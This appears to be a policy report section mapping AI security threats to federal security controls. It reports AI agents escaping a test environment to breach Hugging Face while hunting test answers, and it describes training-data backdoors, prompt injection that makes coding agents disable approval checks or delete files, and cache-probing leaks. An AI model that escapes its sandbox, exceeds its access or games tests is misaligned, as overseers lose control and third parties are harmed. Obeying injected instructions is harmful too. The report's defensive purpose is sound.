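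The owner of a model cannot disable stolen weights the way they could change a stolen password, and they cannot patch the copy or see what people do with it. Filters and account checks that run beside the original model do not come with the file, and the thief can train away the model's own refusals. In early 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. The weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no practical way to recall them.

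Booth and colleagues suggest protecting weights with measures such as encryption, approval by more than one person and computers with no network connection. Encryption helps if a thief takes a disk, but the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may still be able to copy them. Approval by two people corresponds to AC-03(02), Dual Authorization, which is in none of the SP 800-53B baselines.

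When an agency downloads a public model, the weights contain nothing secret until the agency fine-tunes them. After that, they may contain memorised records. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking every model trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict each one to people already allowed to see that data.

### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" on the answers. If the teacher answers question x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

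loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the distillation loss, P is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. If P is 0.2 for every token, the loss is 1.61, and if P is 0.8, the loss is 0.22. An attacker who extracts a small linear model recovers its actual weights, whereas a distilled student has its own weights and imitates the teacher's behaviour. The teacher's written-out reasoning is especially valuable to an attacker because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer.

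Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that covertly distil other developers' models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described later campaigns by seven companies. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

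| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | not applicable |

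All the counts are minimums. The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

Other developers have reported similar campaigns. Google found one that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory in September, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The table includes five of the six, but not StepFun. It also includes Xiaomi, which the agencies did not name.

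The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check most of the underlying account data. The government advisory makes the general accusation more credible. But the number of exchanges does not show how much a student model gained. Moonshot passed some of the answers on to its own customers, and Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

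Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said distillation is common across the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in China's Global Times). Computer Weekly notes that the US developers are also accused of taking other people's work to train their models. Both objections concern whether the complaint is fair, but neither is evidence that fraudulent accounts were not used.

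A single request in such a campaign looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. These measures have had some effect. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, whose safeguards it judged weaker.

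Identity checks are unlikely to end the copying. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to US models in China at 70% to 90% below official prices. Resellers forge identity documents, and some recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. The resellers can then sell their customers' conversations as training data. Uren expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because both ordinary users and AI companies pay for access.

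Distillation itself poses little risk to most agencies, since the models they use belong to vendors. But the campaigns revealed a different risk, that a supplier may send customers' requests to another company's model without their knowledge. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. According to Anthropic, requests relayed by DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database. An agency that buys access to a hosted model should therefore require the supplier to name every company that will process its prompts. It could do so under SA-09 (External System Services), which is in every baseline.

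### Poisoning a language model's training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models train on more text, so by this reasoning they would be harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every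 combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is exp(loss), with the loss computed as in distillation but on the text under test. A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of random choices among 200 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

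The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. To make up 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

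The researchers also tested a backdoor that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage. Another backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on this attack.

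The fine-tuning result probably matters more to agencies, which seldom train large models from scratch. A fine-tuning dataset may contain help-desk conversations or examples written by contractors. An agency might accept a dataset of 100,000 examples because reviewers found problems in only 0.5% of a sample, but that rate could mean 500 bad examples in the full set. Limiting the percentage of suspicious records therefore gives false reassurance.

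The study has important limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best current models have. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. When they continued training the English-to-German model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

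According to the study, earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it had not planted them during the first stage of training. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. The study suggests that poisoning takes much less effort than people thought, but it does not show that anyone could use 250 web pages to control a finished commercial model.

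Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor by chance. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing a million of them every second would take about 250 years. Checking where the data came from before training is more practical. An agency should also keep a clean earlier version of the dataset, which it will need if it discovers the poison later. Booth and colleagues suggest storing training data for later reference where feasible.

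### Model files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if the model inside it is harmless. Many developers have stored models in pickle, a file format from the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and these can include calls to other functions on the computer, so loading the file is much like running a program. An attacker can add a harmful instruction that runs when the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model.

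In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two model files containing harmful code on Hugging Face, a public repository where people share models. Loading either file connected the computer to an outside server. Hugging Face's scanner had missed the code because the files were malformed. Hugging Face removed the files, and the scanner's developers fixed the flaw. ReversingLabs thought the files were probably a test of the attack method.

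Safer formats remove the need to recognise harmful instructions. A safetensors file, for example, contains a description of the weights followed by the numbers, and has no way to call a function. An agency could refuse all pickle files and convert the ones it needs on an isolated computer. Other files in a model's folder could still be unsafe, because some models come with separate Python programs that users must run to load them. The weights in a safetensors file can also contain a backdoor.

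Developers of loading software have added protections for older formats, but these can fail too. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has a setting meant to load only weights. In April 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, already fixed in a newer version, that let a harmful file run code even with the setting on. Agencies should keep the loading software up to date and open unfamiliar models in a sandbox.

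### What does a signature prove?

A cryptographic hash is a short value that software computes from a file. Changing one weight in a model file changes its hash, so a user can detect changes by comparing the hash of the download with the one the publisher announced. This only helps if the attacker could not also change the announced hash.

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in a tool that supplied software packages, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to reach Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were looking for test answers, but an intruder who could change public files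 could replace both a model and the hash on its page.

A digital signature can reveal such a replacement. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. If the publisher keeps the private key outside the repository, an intruder there cannot sign the replacement. Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or signatures for models and their components, and signatures for later changes.

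A signature shows that someone with the private key approved those exact files, but the model could still contain backdoors. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents and then signs the finished weights, every user's signature check will succeed. The check will also succeed if an attacker signs a model with a stolen key.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
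| Matching hash | The file matches the announced value | Whether an attacker changed both |
| Valid signature | The holder of the key approved this exact file | Whether the model has a backdoor |
| Provenance record | Which data, code and earlier models the builder reports using | Whether the record is true and the data were clean |
| Format without code | The weights file has no instructions to run | How the model will behave |

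A provenance record can be useful even when it cannot prove that a model is clean. If researchers find a poisoned dataset two years after its release, developers with good records can identify the models that used it. Booth and colleagues extend this tracking to a model's derivatives. This matters because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. An agency that fine-tunes a model would need to sign the new version and record the hash of the original model.

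### Coding agents and hostile repositories

An attacker can hijack a coding agent by hiding instructions in a project's documentation, code comments or bug reports. If a programmer asks the agent to explain why an unfamiliar project fails, the agent may read those instructions and run the attacker's program. The program could then use any password, cloud account or private repository that the programmer's account can reach.

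Many agents also load a file of standing instructions from the project. A harmful change to this file affects every programmer whose agent opens the project. Reviewers often check code more carefully than text files, so an agency should require the same approval for both.

An agent should not be able to change its own safety settings. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let injected text turn off requests for the user's approval, so the agent could run commands without asking. Keeping those settings outside the folders an agent can edit would prevent this attack. Running the agent in a sandbox that contains no passwords and has limited network access would reduce the damage from others.

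### Compromised extensions and packages

Attackers can also tamper with the coding agent itself. In July 2025, someone exploited an access token with excessive permissions in the build system for Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that programmers add to their code editor as an extension. The attacker inserted a prompt telling the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon included the prompt in an official release of the extension, which people had installed more than 950,000 times.

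Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the harmful code from running and that no customer's systems changed. It withdrew the release and published a clean version. A signature check would not have protected users, because the altered extension did come from Amazon. Narrower permissions for the token or a careful review of the change before release could have stopped the attack earlier.

An attack on Nx succeeded in August 2025. Nx is a package (a bundle of reusable code) that helps programmers build large software projects. Attackers exploited a flaw in the automated process that handled proposed changes to the project, stole the token for publishing new versions and released malicious ones, which were public for just over five hours.

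When a programmer installed one of them, it searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found an AI coding assistant, it prompted the assistant to help with the search and tried to turn off its permission checks. It then posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's own account. The security firm GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 distinct secrets in these repositories. Attackers later used some of the stolen credentials to make victims' private code public.

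The AI assistants already had access to the programmer's files, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in the assistants. An agency should therefore treat an installed assistant as a way for malicious software to search a computer, even if no one has injected a prompt into anything the assistant normally reads.

### Invented packages and insecure code

A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. If the model often generates the same name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. The next programmer or agent to follow the recommendation will install the attacker's package.

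In a study published in 2025, researchers led by Joseph Spracklen tested 16 code-writing models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared again in all ten repetitions. Newer models probably make this mistake much less often. An agent can also check that a package exists before installing it, but the check will pass if an attacker has already registered the name.

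Even a low rate could be worthwhile for an attacker. If an agent suggested the same invented package name once in every 10,000 answers, and programmers asked a million similar questions a month, the name would come up about 100 times a month. An agency can block the attack by letting agents install packages only from its own approved collection, so that any unapproved name produces an error.

Generated code can also be insecure without an attacker's involvement. For example, an agent might build a database query by joining the user's text to a command, which permits SQL injection. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models a set of programming tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and it chose tasks where flaws were likely and tested models that are now old, so 45% is a poor estimate for an ordinary project today.

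Booth and colleagues do not distinguish between code written by people and by AI, because they assume that an organisation will check all of it for vulnerabilities. Checking everything is sensible, but agents can make it harder. A team that used to review 2,000 changed lines a week may now receive 20,000. Automatic scanners can handle the extra volume, which leaves reviewers more time for flaws that scanners tend to miss, such as a page that shows one citizen's benefits to another.

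### Which controls apply?

Weight theft falls mostly under the access control and communications protection families of SP 800-53. The other threats fall largely under supply chain risk management (SR), configuration management (CM), and system and services acquisition (SA), which also covers development.

| Threat | Control | In moderate baseline | What an overlay could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | SR-04, Provenance | No | Record the source and collection date of each dataset |
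| Replaced model file | CM-14, Signed Components | No | Check signatures on weights as well as programs |
| Hostile repository | SA-15, Development Process, Standards, and Tools | Yes | Include coding agents and their instruction files |
| Stolen publishing token | SA-10, Developer Configuration Management | Yes | Accept releases only from the approved build process |
| Compromised extension | CM-03, Configuration Change Control | Yes | Test updates before agents receive them |
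| Malicious or invented package | CM-07(05), Authorized Software | Yes | Apply the approved list to agents' installations |
| Insecure generated code | SA-11(01), Static Code Analysis | No | Scan every change before release |

SR-04 and CM-14 are the most important additions because, without them, an agency could meet the moderate baseline and still not know where its model came from.

Delaying the adoption of new package versions for a short time may be the easiest improvement. An agency that waited a week before adding new versions to its approved collection would not have received the malicious versions of Nx. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so the agency would need a quicker review for those.

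## What can go wrong in the infrastructure that runs a model?

An uncompromised model can still run on a badly protected server. When the contracting officer asks her assistant which supplier made the lowest cleaning bid, the application adds its system prompt and some retrieved passages, then sends everything to a gateway, a program that checks who is asking, chooses a model and records the cost. The gateway forwards the prompt, with an API key, to an inference server. The server queues it with other people's requests and runs the model on an accelerator, usually a graphics chip. Some of the text and intermediate results stay in storage for later use, and logs record the exchange.

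Each point has weaknesses that any online service might have, and others that exist only because a model is running.

| Point | Ordinary weakness | Weakness that comes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the user | Unencrypted traffic | Packet sizes hint at the topic of an encrypted answer |
| Application | A stolen password | Planted text makes answers far longer and more expensive |
| Gateway | A database flaw that exposes keys | Customers who share a provider key may share a cache |
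| Inference server | A memory error in an image decoder | One very long answer delays everyone else's |
| Accelerator | An intruder who mines cryptocurrency | Its memory holds the weights and many users' prompts |
| Stored context | A database open to the internet | Attackers can turn embeddings back into text |
| Logs | Too many people with access | Full prompts contain copies of restricted documents |

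The confirmed attacks described here used ordinary weaknesses. The evidence for the right-hand column comes mostly from researchers.

### Flaws in inference and cluster software

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many computers. Versions before 2.52.0 had a flaw that let a web page run commands on a developer's Ray system, according to *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking for a label beginning with "Mozilla", but a web page can change that label. The attack also uses DNS rebinding, in which a website's name first points to the attacker's server and then to a computer on the victim's side. The browser treats both as the same site and passes the page's commands to Ray.

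The developer only had to visit a malicious page or see a malicious advertisement in Firefox or Safari. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not have helped, because the commands came from the developer's own browser.

The database published the Ray flaw in November 2025, when a fix was already available. Nearly nine months later, on August 17, 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were using it and gave federal agencies three days to update Ray or stop running it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* explains that Ray clusters often hold models, training data and cloud credentials, and that data science teams tend to set them up quickly and forget them.

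The second flaw was in vLLM, a widely used inference server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack in two steps. The attacker first sends an invalid image, and the server's error message reveals an address in its memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't easily find what to overwrite. The leaked address cuts the possibilities from about four billion to about eight.

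The attacker then sends a media file that makes a decoder write past the end of its allotted memory, which can let the attacker run programs on the server. Red Hat, whose AI products include vLLM, judged that a successful attack would compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. An intruder could copy the weights, read prompts, alter answers or shut the server down. The server is exposed because it has to decode images from anyone who may use the model, and neither step requires fooling the model itself. An agency that needs only text could reduce its exposure by turning off image and video input.

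Gateways attract attackers because they store an organisation's keys to several model providers in one place. *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that in April 2026 attackers began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, about 36 hours after the flaw was disclosed. A monthly patching schedule would have been much too slow to prevent this. The flaw was in the code that checks a caller's key, so the attackers did not need a valid one. They could read and possibly change the gateway's database, according to *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026).

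### What a shared cache can reveal

As a model reads a prompt, the server calculates a set of numbers for each token, which the model uses again for every later token. The server can cache these numbers and reuse them for another prompt that begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner and the provider may charge less. If two customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a quick reply or a low charge that somebody else recently sent the same opening text.

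*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, describes a late 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers. The researchers detected caching at eight of them, and seven of those shared the cache across users. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) notes that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation. A gateway can undo this separation by sending every customer's requests through one provider account.

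In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used four requests to test whether one customer could detect another's text through the cache. Customer A sends a long random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated text. The provider reports how many tokens came from the cache each time. If B's first request uses cached tokens and B's second does not, B has detected A's text. A's repeat checks that the cache is working.

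None of the five open-source gateways tested gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five let one customer detect another's text. On OpenRouter, a commercial service that relays requests to many models, 12 of the 28 model labels tested had the same leak.

Detection only tells B whether someone sent a text B already has. Recovering unknown text is harder, but B can guess it piece by piece, because each correct guess extends the opening that matches the cached text. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. If each position had four possible values, this method would need at most 32 guesses, while trying every combination could take 65,536.

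For most agencies this is a modest risk. The attacker needs the exact opening of a text, at least several hundred tokens long, and the attack works only if routing is steady and the text stays in the cache. But if an agency runs one gateway for all its offices, an employee could check whether investigators had submitted a particular document. A separate cache for each user would prevent this, but would give up the savings from text that users share (*Mirage*, 2026). Sun and colleagues instead shared only the public opening, such as tool descriptions, and separated customers after it. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

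### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words in an answer but not the size of each packet. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time, so an observer on the network sees a series of sizes and delays that depends on the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could recognise a topic without decrypting anything. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, then tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

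The best classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models on a measure that combines how many target conversations they found with how many of their flags were correct. McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. In that projection, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models.

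That projection is less certain than it sounds. For four models, the share of flags that were correct fell from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tried to find half the conversations on the target topic instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among 2,343 test questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce this drop, because it corresponds to 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of half a correct flag. The finding of no false alarms therefore comes from a fairly small test, and McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The experiment still shows convincingly that the traffic contains information about the topic.

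Defences sometimes helped only a little in the test. Random padding lowered the attack's score against one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered its score against another from 98.2% to 94.8%, though this worked much better for most models. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably removes the practical risk from current methods. An agency can also have its application send each answer in one piece. This hides the sequence of sizes but not the total size, and staff wait longer to see any text.

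### Prompt logs and document indexes

A full prompt log is largely a copy of other documents. In a RAG prompt with a 20-token question and 3,000 tokens of retrieved passages, the employee wrote less than 1% of the text. If staff ask 2,000 such questions a day, the log gains six million tokens of document text daily. Anyone who can read the log can read these passages, even if the original files had strict permissions. The log also records what people were working on and any passwords they pasted in by mistake.

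Prompts can also leak from a server's memory. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models locally. An attacker with no account uploads a model file whose stated length is greater than its actual length. The server reads past the end of the file into memory that may contain prompts, messages and API keys, and the attacker can then make the server send out that data. Installing the update that fixes the flaw would prevent this, whereas separate log permissions would not.

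A document index needs the same protection as the documents in it. The index holds an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that looks meaningless. Zhou and colleagues report that attackers can turn embeddings, including those from commercial services, back into text close to the original. An agency that encrypts its personnel files but sends their embeddings to an outside database provider has given that provider much of the files' content.

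Deletion is easy to get wrong too. Removing a file from a shared drive may leave its passages in the index and in months of logs. Deleting logs quickly would limit the exposure, but investigators need them after a hijacking. A reasonable compromise is to keep the logs' full text for perhaps 30 days and a record of users, times, files and tool requests for much longer.

### Long answers, runaway loops and large bills

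Two requests of the same length can need very different amounts of computing, because one may produce 50 tokens of output and the other 50,000. Attackers exploit this with prompts that make a model repeat itself or keep it from generating the token that ends an answer.

Attackers can also slow a model through a document it reads. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which a web page contains a decoy puzzle. The model reasons about the puzzle at length before answering the user's question, which slowed responses by up to 46 times on one set of questions. Because the answer itself is normal, the user has little reason to report a problem.

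Suppose a vendor charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and counts hidden reasoning as output. A request with 4,000 input and 500 output tokens costs about two cents. If an attacker plants a puzzle that raises the output to 20,000 tokens, the request costs 31 cents. At 10,000 requests a day, the daily bill rises from $195 to $3,120.

Agents can run up costs faster because they usually send their whole history to the model at each step. An attacker could keep an office assistant agent running by emailing it that a task is complete only when a certain web page shows it as complete, and then never updating the page. A broken tool that the agent keeps retrying would have the same effect without an attacker. The table is based on the assumption that the first step has 5,000 input tokens, each later step adds 1,000, and the model writes 300 tokens per step. The total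 input for n steps is then 5,000n + 500n(n − 1) tokens.

| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost for one assistant | Cost for 400 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290,000 | 6,000 | $0.96 | $384 |
| 30 | 585,000 | 9,000 | $1.89 | $756 |
| 200 | 20,900,000 | 60,000 | $63.60 | $25,440 |

Running ten times as many steps costs 66 times as much. If the vendor charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input, the 200 steps would cost about $7.72. An agency therefore has a strong reason to keep caching despite the leaks.

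A limit of 30 steps would hold the loss from one round of emails to $756. A monthly spending cap for the whole agency is riskier, because an attacker who uses it up shuts everyone out. Limits for each user and task avoid this.

When an agency runs a model on its own server, long answers can delay other requests. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second can write four 500-token answers each second, or one 20,000-token answer every ten seconds. The agency should therefore limit tokens as well as requests.

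Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 50 defences they reviewed was aimed at protecting availability or controlling cost. Despite this research gap, limits on answer length, steps and spending are simple and don't depend on recognising an attack.

Some attackers can stop a service without sending it any prompts. *CVE-2026-27482*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, describes another Ray flaw that let anyone who could reach the control page shut down a running model or delete jobs. Version 2.54.0 fixed the flaw. An agency that had upgraded only to 2.52.0, the minimum for CISA's August deadline, would still have been vulnerable.

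An organisation can also cause its own denial of service through runaway retraining, as NIST warns in its outline. If every repair record triggers 20 minutes of retraining for the maintenance model, and a record arrives every 15 minutes, 96 jobs join the queue each day but only 72 finish, so the queue grows by 24 jobs a day. If the jobs share an accelerator with the forecasting service, forecasts also slow down. Retraining once a night on all the new records, with a fixed share of the hardware, would prevent the backlog.

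### Who can apply, inspect and prove a control?

An agency that hosts a model can set and check every control itself. An agency that buys access from a vendor can still limit what it sends, but it has to rely on the vendor's assurances for many of the other controls.

| Control | Agency hosts the model | Vendor hosts the model | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Agency installs updates and scans for flaws | Vendor does both | A deadline for flaws under attack, and notice of breaches |
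| Cache separation | Agency sets it and can inspect it | Vendor sets it, but the agency can test it with two accounts | A cache that other customers cannot reach |
| Prompt logs | Agency decides who reads them and for how long | Agency cannot see the vendor's copies | Retention period, named access, deletion and no training on prompts |
| Traffic padding | Agency configures its server | Vendor configures the service | Padding, or the option to get answers in one piece |
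| Cost limits | Agency limits tokens and steps | Both can set limits | Hard limits for each key, with alerts |
| Model identity | Agency checks the file's hash | Agency sees only the answers | Notice before any change of model or numerical precision |

An agency's security tests apply only to the model it tested, so it matters whether the provider is serving that same model. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit that compared the Llama models served by nine providers with the weights Meta had released. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers differed statistically from those of the original weights. An agency can run such a comparison only if the weights are public. For a closed model, it can detect changes over time but cannot confirm which model it had at the start. It also cannot verify charges for reasoning tokens that the provider hides.

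Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some accelerators can hide their memory from the server's operator and produce a signed statement of what software is running. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this slowed most language model queries by less than 7%. The vendor has to turn the feature on and let customers check the statement, so the contract also has to require both. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider, and all of them need the provider's cooperation to work.

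Hosting a model on site gives an agency more control but not necessarily more security. Owners have left 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, and a large vendor may well patch faster than a small agency. On-site hosting makes most sense for an agency that has the staff to maintain it, or whose prompts are too sensitive to share.

### What the moderate baseline already covers

Existing controls cover most of the ordinary weaknesses. SI-02 (Flaw Remediation) requires timely updates, CM-08 (System Component Inventory) should reveal forgotten clusters, and SC-07 (Boundary Protection) can keep control pages off the internet. SI-11 (Error Handling) prohibits error messages that help an attacker, such as the one from vLLM. The overlay should state that these controls apply to experimental clusters too. SI-02 leaves the deadline for installing updates blank, and the overlay could set it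 to a period of hours when an internet-facing gateway has a flaw under attack.

Other baseline controls need an explanation of what they mean for a model:

- **SC-04 (Information in Shared System Resources)** should cover prompt caches, including those behind a shared gateway account.
- **AU-09 (Protection of Audit Information)** should give prompt logs at least the protection of the most sensitive document they copy.
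- **SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest)** should cover embeddings as well as the original files.
- **SC-05 (Denial-of-Service Protection)** should count tokens, agent steps and money as well as requests.

The baseline omits two controls relevant to overload. SC-05(03) adds monitoring for denial of service, and SC-06 (Resource Availability) can reserve computing power for important work, such as forecasts that compete with retraining. Both are worth adding for any system that many people depend on. The baseline also omits SC-08(04), which addresses the packet-size leak by concealing or randomising communication patterns. An agency probably needs it only for staff who discuss sensitive subjects over networks that a hostile government or criminal could watch.

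## Do confidentiality, integrity and availability capture every threat?

Federal agencies choose their starting controls based on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. These objectives describe most attacks on AI well, because most end with someone reading, changing or blocking something they shouldn't. They are less useful when a model causes harm even though nobody has broken into it.

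The table sorts the main threats by objective and by the assets that NIST plans to protect: the model's artifacts, related information in its infrastructure, and its output.

| Threat | Asset hit | Objective harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Output | Integrity |
| Poisoning or a backdoor | Artifacts, then output | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Membership inference or data extraction | Artifacts (training data) | Confidentiality |
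| Weight theft or model extraction | Artifacts | Confidentiality |
| Malicious model file or package | Infrastructure | All three |
| Prompt injection against a chatbot | Infrastructure and output | Confidentiality or integrity |
| False document in a RAG store | Infrastructure, then output | Integrity |
| Agent hijacking | Infrastructure and output | All three |
| False approval passed between agents | Output, then infrastructure | Integrity |
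| Leak through a shared cache or packet sizes | Infrastructure | Confidentiality |
| Very long answers or runaway loops | Infrastructure | Availability, and the budget |
| Misuse of a working model | Output | Often none |
| False or biased output with no attacker | Output | Integrity, but only in a loose sense |
| Agent that exceeds its limits uninstructed | Infrastructure, sometimes another organisation's | Any or none |

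### Attacks that are hard to classify

A hijacked agent can compromise all three objectives within a minute. Suppose a stranger's email makes the contracting officer's assistant send out the bid comparison, lower one supplier's price in the stored copy and delete that supplier's original bid. The leak breaches confidentiality, and the changed price compromises integrity. The deletion compromises availability, because the officer can't open the bid, and also integrity, because the federal definition covers destruction as well as alteration.

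Each kind of harm needs a different repair. The agency can restore the deleted bid from a backup and compare the altered file with an older version. But it can't make the stranger forget the prices, so it may have to run the competition again. An incident form that records only one security objective would leave out most of this work.

A false support ticket in a RAG store harms the integrity of the answer, but an integrity check on the files would find nothing wrong. The attacker submitted the ticket through the proper channel, and nobody changed it afterwards.

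An attack can raise an agency's costs without harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a puzzle planted in a model's input can make it reason at length, which increases the agency's bill while staff still get their answers. FIPS 199 counts financial loss as an impact only when it results from a loss of one of those three objectives. If the agency has a spending cap, the same attack shuts the service down, which is an ordinary availability problem.

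### How write access can raise a system from moderate to high

An agency determines a system's FIPS 199 level by rating each type of information in it for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It takes the highest rating for each of these objectives, then the highest of those three. Moderate impact includes significant financial loss and injuries that are not life-threatening. High impact includes deaths and life-threatening injuries.

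Suppose an agency runs the water treatment plant for a national park and uses a predictive maintenance model for the plant's pumps. At first, engineers read the model's forecasts and decide what to repair. Later, the agency lets the same model stop any pump it predicts will fail, including the pumps that add chlorine.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
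| Sensor readings | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Repair forecasts | Low | Moderate | Low |
| **System that only forecasts** | Low | **Moderate** | Low |
| Commands to pumps | Low | High | Moderate |
| **System that also sends commands** | Low | **High** | Moderate |

A wrong forecast could lead to an expensive breakdown, but an engineer could question it first. If the forecasts stopped, the engineers could go back to servicing pumps on a fixed schedule. A wrong command could stop the chlorine while the rest of the plant kept supplying water, and people could become dangerously ill. The model has the same weights and accuracy in both systems, but one added permission raises the level from moderate to high.

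These ratings depend on judgement. If the engineers approved every forecast without reading it, the first system would be nearly as dangerous as the second, and an assessor could reasonably rate it high too.

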